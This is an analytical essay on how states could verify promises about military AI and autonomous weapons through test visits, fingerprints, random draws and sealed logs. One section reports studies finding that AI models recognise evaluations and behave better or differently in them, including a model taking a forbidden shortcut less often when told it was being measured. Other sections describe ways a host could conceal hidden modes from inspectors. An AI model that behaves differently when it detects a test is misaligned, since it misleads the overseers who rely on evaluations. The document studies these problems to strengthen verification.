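METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

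An earlier paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was written under seemingly stricter terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked solely from the company's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Two cases are weak evidence, but military hosts could easily follow the same pattern and redact more when they have shown more.

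OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms that Transluce and Apollo have published are fairly detailed:

- **Transluce** has six weeks of access to a handful of models, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves its staff and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.
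- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

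Critics consider this access too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states that its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

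### What rival states could copy

The most useful term for states to copy is the visitors' right to disclose what the host withheld and whether it affected their conclusions. A report on the munition could state that the visitors never saw the target scores and so couldn't rule out a hidden link. Readers would then know how much to trust the report, without the host having to reveal the scores. States could also copy the ban on redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable.

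No rival would let the host decide which facts count as secret, as Anthropic does when it redacts its own report. A neutral expert who had seen everything could judge the redactions instead. METR did something similar for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), reading the unredacted report and reviewing the redactions made for the public version.

Redaction also protects secrets only from the report's readers. METR's staff know what Anthropic removed, but METR doesn't sell a competing model. A rival's officers would remember that the munition turns back after three seconds of jamming even if the published report left it out, and their air force could use the information in a war. Rivals therefore have to agree on what to hide before the visit begins. Terms like those between Anthropic and METR would suit a neutral team much better. Harack and colleagues expect methods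 that satisfy militaries to protect most commercial secrets too, but methods that protect commercial secrets may not satisfy militaries.

Soldiers can't talk to visitors as freely as company employees can talk to METR, because an officer who tells a foreign team about a problem may go to prison, not just annoy a manager. The host could give a few testers written permission to answer questions about the claim. This would resemble OpenAI's list of approved employees and have the same drawback, since the visitors might never meet the person who knows about a fault.

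A well-designed weapons test has one advantage over the company assessments, because the claim about the munition can be much more precise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and warns against building safety standards on evaluators' opaque judgement. In a weapons test, if both sides have agreed beforehand what counts as an attack and how many runs to fly, a report of "20 valid runs, no unauthorised attacks" leaves little room for judgement, even if the host has redacted almost everything else.

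## Showing that the tested system is the one in service

A report of 20 clean runs describes a few munitions, in one configuration, during one week. After the visitors leave, the host's technicians can load different software into every munition it owns without changing how the weapons look. Harack and colleagues call this the "software update problem". It is the main technical limit on what a test visit can prove, and it affects honest hosts too, since updating software is part of maintaining weapons properly.

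### How tested and fielded weapons come to differ

A dishonest host could prepare a special version of the system for the visitors, so that the munitions at the range always wait for approval while those in the depots do not.

A country could more simply use the same software everywhere and include a setting that removes the constraint. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned of such switches in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. FlightGlobal named three weapons that a software change alone could make fully autonomous: the Israeli Harop loitering munition and two experimental combat drones, the American X-47B and the British Taranis. A country that buys a drone could make the change after delivery, so observers who visit the manufacturer's test range would learn little about the customers' drones.

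Gubrud and Altmann also saw reason for optimism, because a military would need to test a powerful autonomous weapon extensively in its autonomous mode before relying on it, and large tests are hard to hide. This was more reassuring in 2013 than it is today, because engineers can now do much of the work in simulation and test a small drone over any empty field.

Routine updates cause the same problem even when the host is honest. An update that helps the munition see through fog might also change how long it retains an old approval. If the host updates its software every week and the visitors come every six months, they will test one version in 26.

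Systems that keep learning in service can diverge without any update, so two drones that left the factory identical may behave differently after one has spent a month in the desert.

People can also use the same software differently in war than in the test. An operator who studied each target for 20 seconds at the range may spend two seconds on it in a war, with six munitions in the air. A commander might replace the operator with a program that sends the approvals. The munition would still wait for a command, as the host promised, but no human would have given it. Harack and colleagues point out that an enemy could then jam the link, because the weapon has to stay in contact with the remote program.

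### What Volkswagen's cars did under test

A product can behave differently in a test than in normal use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. The software detected a test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it made the controls less effective, and the cars with smaller engines emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

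The first of these cars were 2009 models, but the EPA did not issue a notice of violation until September 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced that California was investigating too. In November the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating with larger engines in model years 2014 to 2016. Company officials then told the EPA that all the three-litre diesels Volkswagen had sold in the United States since 2009 had the device. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

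The cars that passed the test had the same software as the cars on the road, so an inspector comparing them would have found no difference. Proving that a tested drone is identical to those in service isn't enough if the drone can tell when it is at a test range and behave differently there.

The EPA responded by making its tests harder to predict. Within a week of the first notice, it told manufacturers that it would start screening for such devices, and NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests. Visitors to a military range can copy this only in part, by asking for flights at places they choose, because they cannot obtain a loitering munition and test it wherever they like, as the university researchers could with an ordinary car.

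### AI models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect a test, but some advanced AI models recognise tests without being programmed to. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in 2026 that some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

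*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by showing them records of both. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three American companies' model families, the newest model did best. The study asked the models directly, so it doesn't show how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

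Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported findings by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed:

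- In a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told that the exercise measured its behaviour. The previous version hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and a false one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.
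- Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

A model that behaves better in tests than in service gives observers false assurance, while one that behaves worse may lead them to suspect an honest host of cheating. In one case described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

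Military systems built on large general-purpose models are the most exposed. Help Net Security reports that defence contractors make AI systems that assign tasks to drones and propose sequences of strikes, and that several work with frontier AI companies: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin with Meta. Models that sort incoming reports for a command network could be affected too. A small program that recognises trucks in a munition's video is much less likely to be, although its programmers could still make it behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

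Hosts and visitors can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use. An OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describes starting tests from real conversations with an earlier model, after removing identifying details. A military could use reports and radar tracks from a recent exercise. But the most realistic material is also the most secret, and the visitors would have to trust the host to supply it. Given Hsu and Arnesen's results, they should also keep the claim and the pass criteria out of what the model reads.

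### Fingerprints and sealed copies

Comparing the tested software with the software in service is easier than explaining how either works. Visitors can take home a digital fingerprint of the software they saw tested. Nobody can reconstruct the software from this fingerprint, but visitors can compare it months later with the fingerprint of the software in a munition at a depot.

It is difficult to get a true fingerprint from the munition in the depot because the host controls what the munition's computer reports. If inspectors connect their own reader to its memory instead, they could copy the whole program.

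Harack and colleagues looked for ways to check which model is installed in a weapon, and the least speculative one they found would keep the model secret even from inspectors who handle the weapon. Both sides would watch technicians load the approved model in a secure facility. The munition would then encrypt the model with a key that exists only in its own hardware, and both sides would record the fingerprint of the encrypted version. Inspectors could later check that fingerprint on any munition, perhaps even on wreckage. As far as Harack and colleagues know, nobody has built the hardware. They estimate that building it would take several years of focused effort, if it is feasible at all.

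CSET's study of AI verification suggests monitoring the weapon from outside as well. A computer gives off faint radiation as it runs code, and a sensor fixed to the weapon could check that radiation for changes in its pattern. Harack and colleagues consider this very speculative, especially against a state that is trying to deceive the sensor. A host would also worry about what else the sensor was recording.

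Stronger measures would restrict which models the weapon can run. Its chips could be designed to run only licensed models, or the manufacturer could bind one model permanently to each drone. Permanent binding would rule out updates, and an army can't fight for long with drones it can't adapt to new jamming. Licences raise the fear that someone else could switch the weapons off. Harack and colleagues recall that when the United States considered sharing with Pakistan its technology for securing nuclear weapons, the Pakistani government worried that the technology might let Washington block the use of Pakistan's weapons.

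Even a perfect fingerprint shows only whether the software has changed, not whether the change matters. It also can't reveal a hidden mode that was already in the approved software.

At the end of the visit, the two sides would lock a copy of the tested software in a safe that needs a key from each of them. If a later fingerprint didn't match, a neutral team could compare the current software with the sealed copy and report the kind of change it found. The visitors could also ask for a flight comparison, with the old software in five munitions and the current software in five others, flown in random order. This would show them whether the two groups behaved differently without their having to read any code. The risk for the host is that a thief who opened the safe would get the entire model.

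### Drawing drones at random

Visitors can make a special version for the range much riskier for the host by choosing drones from its operational stocks. Suppose the host declares 200 drones and ten of them carry altered software. If the visitors draw 30 by lot, the chance that they get at least one altered drone is:

1 − (190/200 × 189/199 × … × 161/171) ≈ 81%

The first fraction is the chance that the first drone is unaltered, the second is the chance that the next one is too, and so on for all 30. The visitors would have to draw 51 drones to reach 95%. The result also depends heavily on how many drones the host has altered.

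| Altered drones among 200 | Chance that a draw of 30 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 97% |

Drawing an altered drone helps only if the inspectors can recognise it. If their checks catch an altered drone half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the ten falls from 81% to about 55%. If the forbidden mode stays off during the checks, the chance falls to zero. The two sides should also seal the data ports of all 200 drones before the draw, because a technician could otherwise reload a drone's software while the inspectors walk across the hangar.

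The calculation holds only if the host declared every drone. If it kept the ten altered ones in an undeclared warehouse, the visitors could inspect all 200 declared drones and find nothing. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all remotely operated weapons with an international body. An unregistered drone that turned up in combat would then be a violation, whatever software it carried. But a state that builds cheap drones in dozens of workshops may struggle to count them even if it wants to comply.

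A random draw also can't detect a change that hasn't happened yet. The host could keep the tested software on all 200 drones in peacetime, then install different software on all of them on the first day of a war.

### Notice of updates and repeat visits

The host could report each update, along with the new fingerprint and a list of the tests it had repeated. A change to the software that controls attacks could trigger another visit, while a new map would need only a report. But the visitors can't confirm that an update contains only a map unless a neutral team or the visitors themselves inspect it. An unreported update will be discovered only if someone checks a fingerprint.

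Repeat visits at unpredictable times would make undeclared changes riskier. If a host ran forbidden software for three months of the year, a visit on a random day would have a 25% chance of falling within those months. With four such visits, the chance that at least one would do so rises to about 68%. But the visits help only if inspectors arrive before the host can restore the approved version. Reinstalling software on a few drones may take an hour, and foreign inspectors usually need longer than that to reach a site after landing in the country.

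### Logs and inquiries after an incident

Of these remedies, only logs cover what operators do in a war. In Altmann and Gubrud's scheme, the state keeps sealed records of every attack and gives an international body only their fingerprints. The control station also sends the fingerprint of each attack order to the weapon over the radio link. If the weapon has stored that fingerprint, the station and the weapon were in contact, and the order must have an earlier timestamp than the shot. The weapon could also require a physical key from both the operator and the commander, so the record would identify who was responsible.

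This system would make it harder to hide a program that pressed the button for the operator, because the operator's hands are on video. The recordings also show how long the operator looked at the target.

Loitering munitions are harder to check because they destroy themselves and their records when they hit the target. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station before the attack, but jamming would block that transmission, and the host's promise covers what the munition does when jammed. Investigators could still check whether the control station had recorded an approval before it lost contact. If the munition attacked with no approval on record, they would have good reason to suspect that the host had broken its promise.

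The scheme also depends on the state recording every attack, but the state could leave some out. Altmann proposes collecting witness statements and searching the internet for signs of violations. Harack and colleagues warn that full records may need more storage than a weapon has room for if it stays deployed for months.

When an attack looks suspicious, an inquiry can examine the logs, the wreckage and the sealed reference copy together. The 22 model practices already suggest that governments consider agreeing on which serious incidents to investigate. Volkswagen's later admissions suggest that an investigation can uncover more than the original tests did, but the American authorities could prosecute the company, and no investigator has similar power over a foreign army. An inquiry also comes after the attack and examines one weapon out of perhaps thousands. Its main value may be deterrence,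 since an officer thinking about switching off a constraint would know that someone might later recover the drone.

### Which remedies need access to the software

Altmann thinks armed forces would regard an inspection of their weapon software as much too intrusive. Several of the remedies avoid one, but most of those still depend on the host's honesty.

| Remedy | Does it need access to the software? | What the host would have to accept |
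|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint computed by the host | No | Very little |
| Fingerprint read from the weapon's memory | Yes, with today's hardware | A foreign device connected to its weapons |
| Sealed reference copy | Only if someone opens it to compare versions | The risk of theft |
| Flight tests of randomly drawn drones | No | Revealing how many drones it has and where |
| Notice of updates | No, unless someone checks what changed | Revealing how often it updates |
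| Sealed attack logs | No | Handing over combat records months later |
| Inquiry after an incident | Often | Investigators examining its weapons and records |

States that refuse all access to their software could still allow flight tests of randomly drawn drones, give notice of updates and keep sealed attack logs. Together, these measures would expose many careless updates and make it risky to show visitors a special version. The logs could also reveal a hidden attack mode, but only after someone had used it. To rule out such a mode beforehand, inspectors would need to understand the software. Even then, the host could replace it the next day unless something like Harack and colleagues' unbuilt hardware prevented or revealed the change.

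## Getting allies and rivals to agree, and handling disputes

Random draws, notices of updates and sealed logs all need the host's consent, and governments give it most readily to allies. Australia, Britain and the United States already test military AI together under AUKUS, their security partnership. Britain hosted the partnership's first trial of AI and autonomy at Upavon in Wiltshire in April 2023, with more than 70 military staff, officials and contractors. Equipment from the three countries worked as a single swarm to find and track military targets, and the British government said that the teams exchanged AI models and retrained some of them in flight. Later that year, scientists from the three countries met in South Australia to see how robotic vehicles coped with electronic attack. No host would willingly show a rival how it retrains its models or how its vehicles cope with electronic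 attack.

NATO's DIANA had more than 180 affiliated test centres in 2024. These mainly give companies somewhere to try out their products, so the allies share facilities there more than results. Sharing data can be awkward even within the alliance. In May 2026, Defense News cited a NATO official as saying that the 32 members were sharing commercial data through exceptions and workarounds.

Joint testing by allies does little to reassure a rival. Allies test together to make their forces fight better, which is what the rival fears. An ally that noticed a forbidden mode would have good reason not to disclose it publicly. If allies vouched for 95% of honest hosts and 90% of cheating ones, their word should raise a rival's confidence that a host is honest from 50% to only about 51%.

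Allies can still help by rehearsing visits. One ally could secretly load altered software into 20 of its drones and challenge another to find them during a mock visit. If the visitors found 12 of the 20, both allies would have a rough idea of how often a real visit would miss a violation. They could publish the method and the score without revealing anything about a weapon in service.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

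The United States and China spent much of 2026 arranging talks. China had raised AI when President Trump met General Secretary Xi in South Korea in October 2025, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth, according to CNAS (2026). In May 2026 the leaders agreed in Beijing to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University.

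In September, after Xi visited the White House, the American summary of the meeting referred to a Super Intelligence Dialogue and announced a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese summary affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification or enforcement, and treats them as confidence-building measures.

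The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI. But according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this will work. The scope is also unclear, because one headline for the article refers to "any military decisions" and another to major strikes. A pledge covering any decision would require a person to be involved each time a small drone attacks, while one covering only major strikes might exempt most drones. A visiting team could not design a test until the two governments had settled the scope.

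### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision the rest support.

Most countries at a meeting in September 2026 supported a draft text on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, on the grounds that the law of war already covers these weapons. Russia, India and Turkey were among the states that agreed. American diplomats formally approached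 at least six countries to win support.

The members met again in November for a review conference but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

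Neither the UN decision nor the American-Chinese statements gave anyone a right to watch another state's tests. The experts could still write one into their text by 2028, even if the text isn't binding. Although the Vienna Document is only politically binding, foreign officers have visited thousands of military sites under it. Consensus is the harder problem, because the states whose tests others most want to see can block the provision.

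Talks outside the UN have had the same problem. The United States and China declined to join the declaration from a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Washington has even less to build on with Russia, because New START expired that same month.

### American and Chinese proposals in the Brookings paper

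Academics and think-tank researchers have gone into more detail than the American and Chinese governments. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Brookings Institution in September 2026, sets out an American view by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, a Washington think tank, and a Chinese view by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and CISS have run since 2019.

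Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim would struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Jiang wanted explicit red lines to stop AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the term to justify different amounts of autonomy.

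AsiaOne mentions no test visits among the proposals, and most of the proposals would be hard to check on a test range. For example, no trial can show who would be allowed to start a cyberattack in a crisis. The shared definition is the exception, because visitors need one before they can decide what counts as a failure. Writing that definition may take a long time. Shanahan, who helped edit the 22 model practices, recalled that Americans and Chinese talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both sides wrote down their definitions. Americans might say "system" where the Chinese said "platform", according to CNAS (2024).

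The hotline may be of little use in an emergency, because Chinese officials may not answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that they refused to answer American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Visits that the two sides scheduled months ahead would suit such a bureaucracy better than an urgent call. Each side would also have some knowledge of how the other's systems fail before anything went wrong.

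Neither the Chinese nor the American government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China has an obvious office to negotiate with, because one Foreign Ministry department handles AI, nuclear weapons and missiles. American policy is spread across the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, which might have to settle several disagreements before the United States could offer access. CISS has called for "managed competition" based on transparency and predictability, and test visits would fit that approach well. But Beijing warns that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it might see a demand to inspect its drones as such a pretext.

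### What other states want

Most countries will never build advanced military AI, but they may buy it or border a country that has it. In 2025 UNIDIR ran five regional consultations on military AI, with meetings in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports that participants worried about escalation, supply chain security and armed groups obtaining the technology. They wanted practical tools for applying agreed principles.

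Some countries lack the experts, data and institutions to judge a military AI system. A right to send a visiting team would be worth little to them unless somebody trained and paid for the team. An agreement could let several small states send a team together, or reserve places for their engineers on an international team.

Participants asked for structured, neutral and independent channels for dealing with other states and industry. Many states preferred to negotiate within the UN. That points towards visits under an international body, open to all, rather than a private arrangement between two great powers. But the UN works slowly, as more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons have shown. In July, Yang (2026) reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that UNIDIR's own head was calling for pragmatic dialogue.

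Companies came up in every region. Participants thought manufacturers shape military AI through their design choices, data and testing, and that states need to engage them in a more organised way. A small state that imports drones could use its purchasing contract to get access that diplomacy would not provide, for instance by requiring the manufacturer to repeat certain tests in front of the state's officers. The state would learn about its own drones from the results, but not about its neighbour's.

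### Three inspections or seven

No amount of access will remove all doubt, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. Scientists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake by its tremors, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven.

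Daley stresses that no technical expert had worked out either number. Each was a political judgement that weighed how much uncertainty a government should accept against the spying that inspections would allow. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

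A simplified calculation shows why science could not settle the matter. Imagine 100 unexplained tremors in a year, of which ten are secret explosions, and inspectors who visit sites at random and always recognise an explosion. With three visits, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98) ≈ 27%

With seven visits it is about 53%. Seven is clearly better, but nothing in the arithmetic says that 27% is too low.

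Whether visits deter cheating depends partly on what happens to a state that gets caught. If the chance of being caught is 27%, a state that weighs its average gains and losses will hold back only if its loss from being caught would be more than about 2.7 times its gain from cheating undetected. If the chance is 53%, the loss needs to be only about 0.9 times the gain. Governments that can't agree on more visits can therefore make up some of the difference by agreeing on heavier penalties, if everyone believes they will impose them.

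Daley's warning about monitoring the computers that train AI models also applies to test ranges. Limits that protect the host's secrets leave some doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of an agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. They could easily attack a minister who had promised certainty before the first visit, so it would be wiser to publish in advance what the visits are likely to miss.

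States may also agree only on what they can easily check, as they did in 1963. An agreement might cover stop commands but not how a drone chooses its targets. That would still be useful, as long as nobody presented it as a limit on autonomous weapons in general. Daley points out that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A state that expects a lasting advantage from its AI has little reason to warn others about it.

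### Reciprocity, quotas and the visiting team

Rivals normally insist on equal treatment, but the same number of visits can be worth more to one side than the other. One country may have forty types of autonomous weapon while the other has four. The United States also publishes far more about its testing than China does, so a Chinese team would learn less new information at an American test range than an American team would at a Chinese one. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) lists such differences in military capability as an obstacle to any agreement of this kind, along with sensitivities about who proposes what and when.

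The simplest way to keep the exchange even is for each side to open a test of the same promise on a similar weapon, rather than to host the same number of visits. For example, both could test what a loitering munition does when it loses its radio link. If one side shows everything first, the other can learn from it and then cancel its own test. To prevent this, the two teams could travel in the same week and exchange their reports on the same day.

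A quota on visits protects the host from constant inspection and makes the other side prioritise the systems that worry it most. But a single quota for every purpose would be a mistake, since a state that had used up its visits on routine checks could not request another if it became suspicious late in the year. The agreement could keep one or two visits a year in reserve for such cases. A visit that the host cuts short should not count towards the quota.

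The two sides then have to decide who sends the team. A rival's own officers will convince the rival's government, but the host least wants them on its range. For monitoring computing, Daley suggests a technical secretariat that both sides govern together. It would receive narrowly defined records and ask for managed access when the evidence looked wrong. A similar body could run test visits. Neutral engineers would handle the logs and radio recordings, while one officer from the rival watched the munition and chose when to start the jammer. This would keep the most sensitive data from the rival without requiring the rival to take everything on trust. To stop either side from filling the team with its own supporters, the secretariat could draw members by lot from a list that both sides had vetted, as under Open Skies.

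### Refusals and failed tests

Hosts will sometimes refuse a request to observe a test. One refusal is weak evidence of cheating, but governments tend to grow more suspicious as refusals accumulate. If honest hosts refuse 40% of requests and cheaters refuse 60%, a single refusal should raise the estimated probability of cheating from 50% to 60%. Three refusals would raise it to 77% if each had a separate cause. But a host that is hiding a secret radar at its range will refuse every time for that same reason, so the second and third refusals add almost no evidence. Visitors can learn more by asking to see the same test at another range.

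Failed tests need careful handling, because if one failure leads to sanctions, hosts will offer only tests they are sure to pass, or none. Most failures will be technical faults, not violations, and a host that discovers a fault in front of foreign observers has at least shown that the test was real. CNAS warns that breaking one part of an agreement can undermine the rest as states lose trust, and that in a crisis states can use a violation as an excuse to escalate.

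Daley recommends that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. For test visits, the terms might look like this:

| Event | First response | If that does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The host rejects a date | It offers another within 30 days | Both sides treat it as a refusal |
| The host refuses a visit | It explains why in writing and offers another way to answer the question | The other side may cancel one visit to its own ranges |
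| The system fails the agreed test | The host looks for the cause, and the visitors return for a repeat | The host withdraws the claim or stops using the system in those conditions |
| Visitors find a forbidden mode that the host did not declare | The host explains it and the visitors examine more systems | Governments treat it as a significant breach |

The penalties for refusing are deliberately mild. The host loses one return visit, but the arrangement continues. Finding an undeclared mode is different because the host would find it much harder to explain as a fault.

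A list of consequences will not stop a state that has decided to break an agreement. CNAS gives the example of India and China, whose agreements to limit forces along their border did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onwards. But the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, so the agreements may still have saved lives. Soviet warships also bumped American ones in the 1980s, more than a decade after the two navies had agreed on rules for encounters at sea, though the rules had made collisions less frequent and less severe.

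Visits between the United States and China could stop just when they would be most useful. CNAS observes that Beijing seems to treat military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, and so cuts them off when relations are bad. A fixed calendar might help a little, because cancelling a scheduled visit is more visible than failing to arrange one.

### Settling a disputed finding

Parties that agree on a list of breaches can still disagree about what happened. For example, the host blamed the unexplained signal from run 14 on a passing lorry. If the signal came from a hidden link, the munition's restraint in that run proves nothing, but if the host is right, it has done nothing wrong.

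The simplest way to find out whether the lorry caused the signal is to repeat the run. The host clears the road, the visitors set up a second receiver, and the munition flies the same approach. If the signal comes back, the lorry was not the cause. If it doesn't, the cause remains uncertain, because the host could have switched off the link.

A small panel could then examine the sealed recordings. Each side would name one expert, and the two would choose three more from countries acceptable to both. The panel should decide by majority, since requiring consensus would give the accused state a veto, as it does for every member of the UN convention. Limiting the panel to facts would also help. Engineers can establish that a signal on a certain frequency began two seconds before the munition turned away. Governments will want to judge for themselves whether this breaks a promise, and they are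 more likely to accept a panel that leaves that judgement to them.

The panel has to be able to answer "unresolved". If it had to choose between guilty and innocent, it would sometimes reach a confident but wrong verdict. If the visitors damaged a recording, the panel should not hold its absence against the host.

Governments also have to decide how long to keep a dispute private. A private period gives an honest host time to find the fault without being humiliated, but it also lets a dishonest host stall. Sixty days might be enough. The report and any dissents would then go to every party to the agreement, including states that never sent a team, since they also have an interest in the outcome.

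### Where to begin

Starting with allies is the easiest way to get experience. CNAS suggests that like-minded countries can form "islands" of agreement that influence others over time, and that countries that act early have a good chance of shaping how others see the problem. But rivals may think the group's rules are written against them. The A Coruña declaration shows that a group of willing states can proceed without the two countries that matter most.

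Unofficial experts can talk when governments won't. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Chinese and European specialists held four meetings on AI and security in 2024 and 2025. Unofficial experts also produced the 22 model practices. They are good at sorting out definitions, but they can't open a test range. They could run a joint trial with commercial drones and software that anyone can download, to learn how often observers miss a planted violation without requiring any military to reveal anything.

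A single narrow promise between two rivals would be the most valuable start and the hardest to get. In May 2026 CNAS urged Trump to begin with human control of nuclear weapons and to move the discussion to working-level experts. A promise on nuclear control would build on the agreement between Biden and Xi, but observers could hardly verify it by visiting a test.

Another CNAS idea would suit a test range much better. In a 2024 study, CNAS recommends that the United States and China extend their existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air to uncrewed craft, and agree on a signal for craft whose operators have lost control of them. An uncrewed boat might flash a particular light and broadcast a radio code. Observers could cut the boat's control link and check whether the signal appeared, how quickly, and whether a nearby ship could recognise it in poor weather. The host would reveal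 very little, because it wants the other navy to see the signal.

Both navies would gain from the test, since neither wants to mistake a drifting boat for an attacker. The host would also have less reason to rig it, because a signal that failed at sea would put its own boat at risk. A host could still send the signal falsely to pass off a deliberate approach as an accident, and no visit could rule that out. But two rivals that completed the test would have a working team list, an agreed report form and perhaps one resolved dispute to build on when they moved on to testing weapons.
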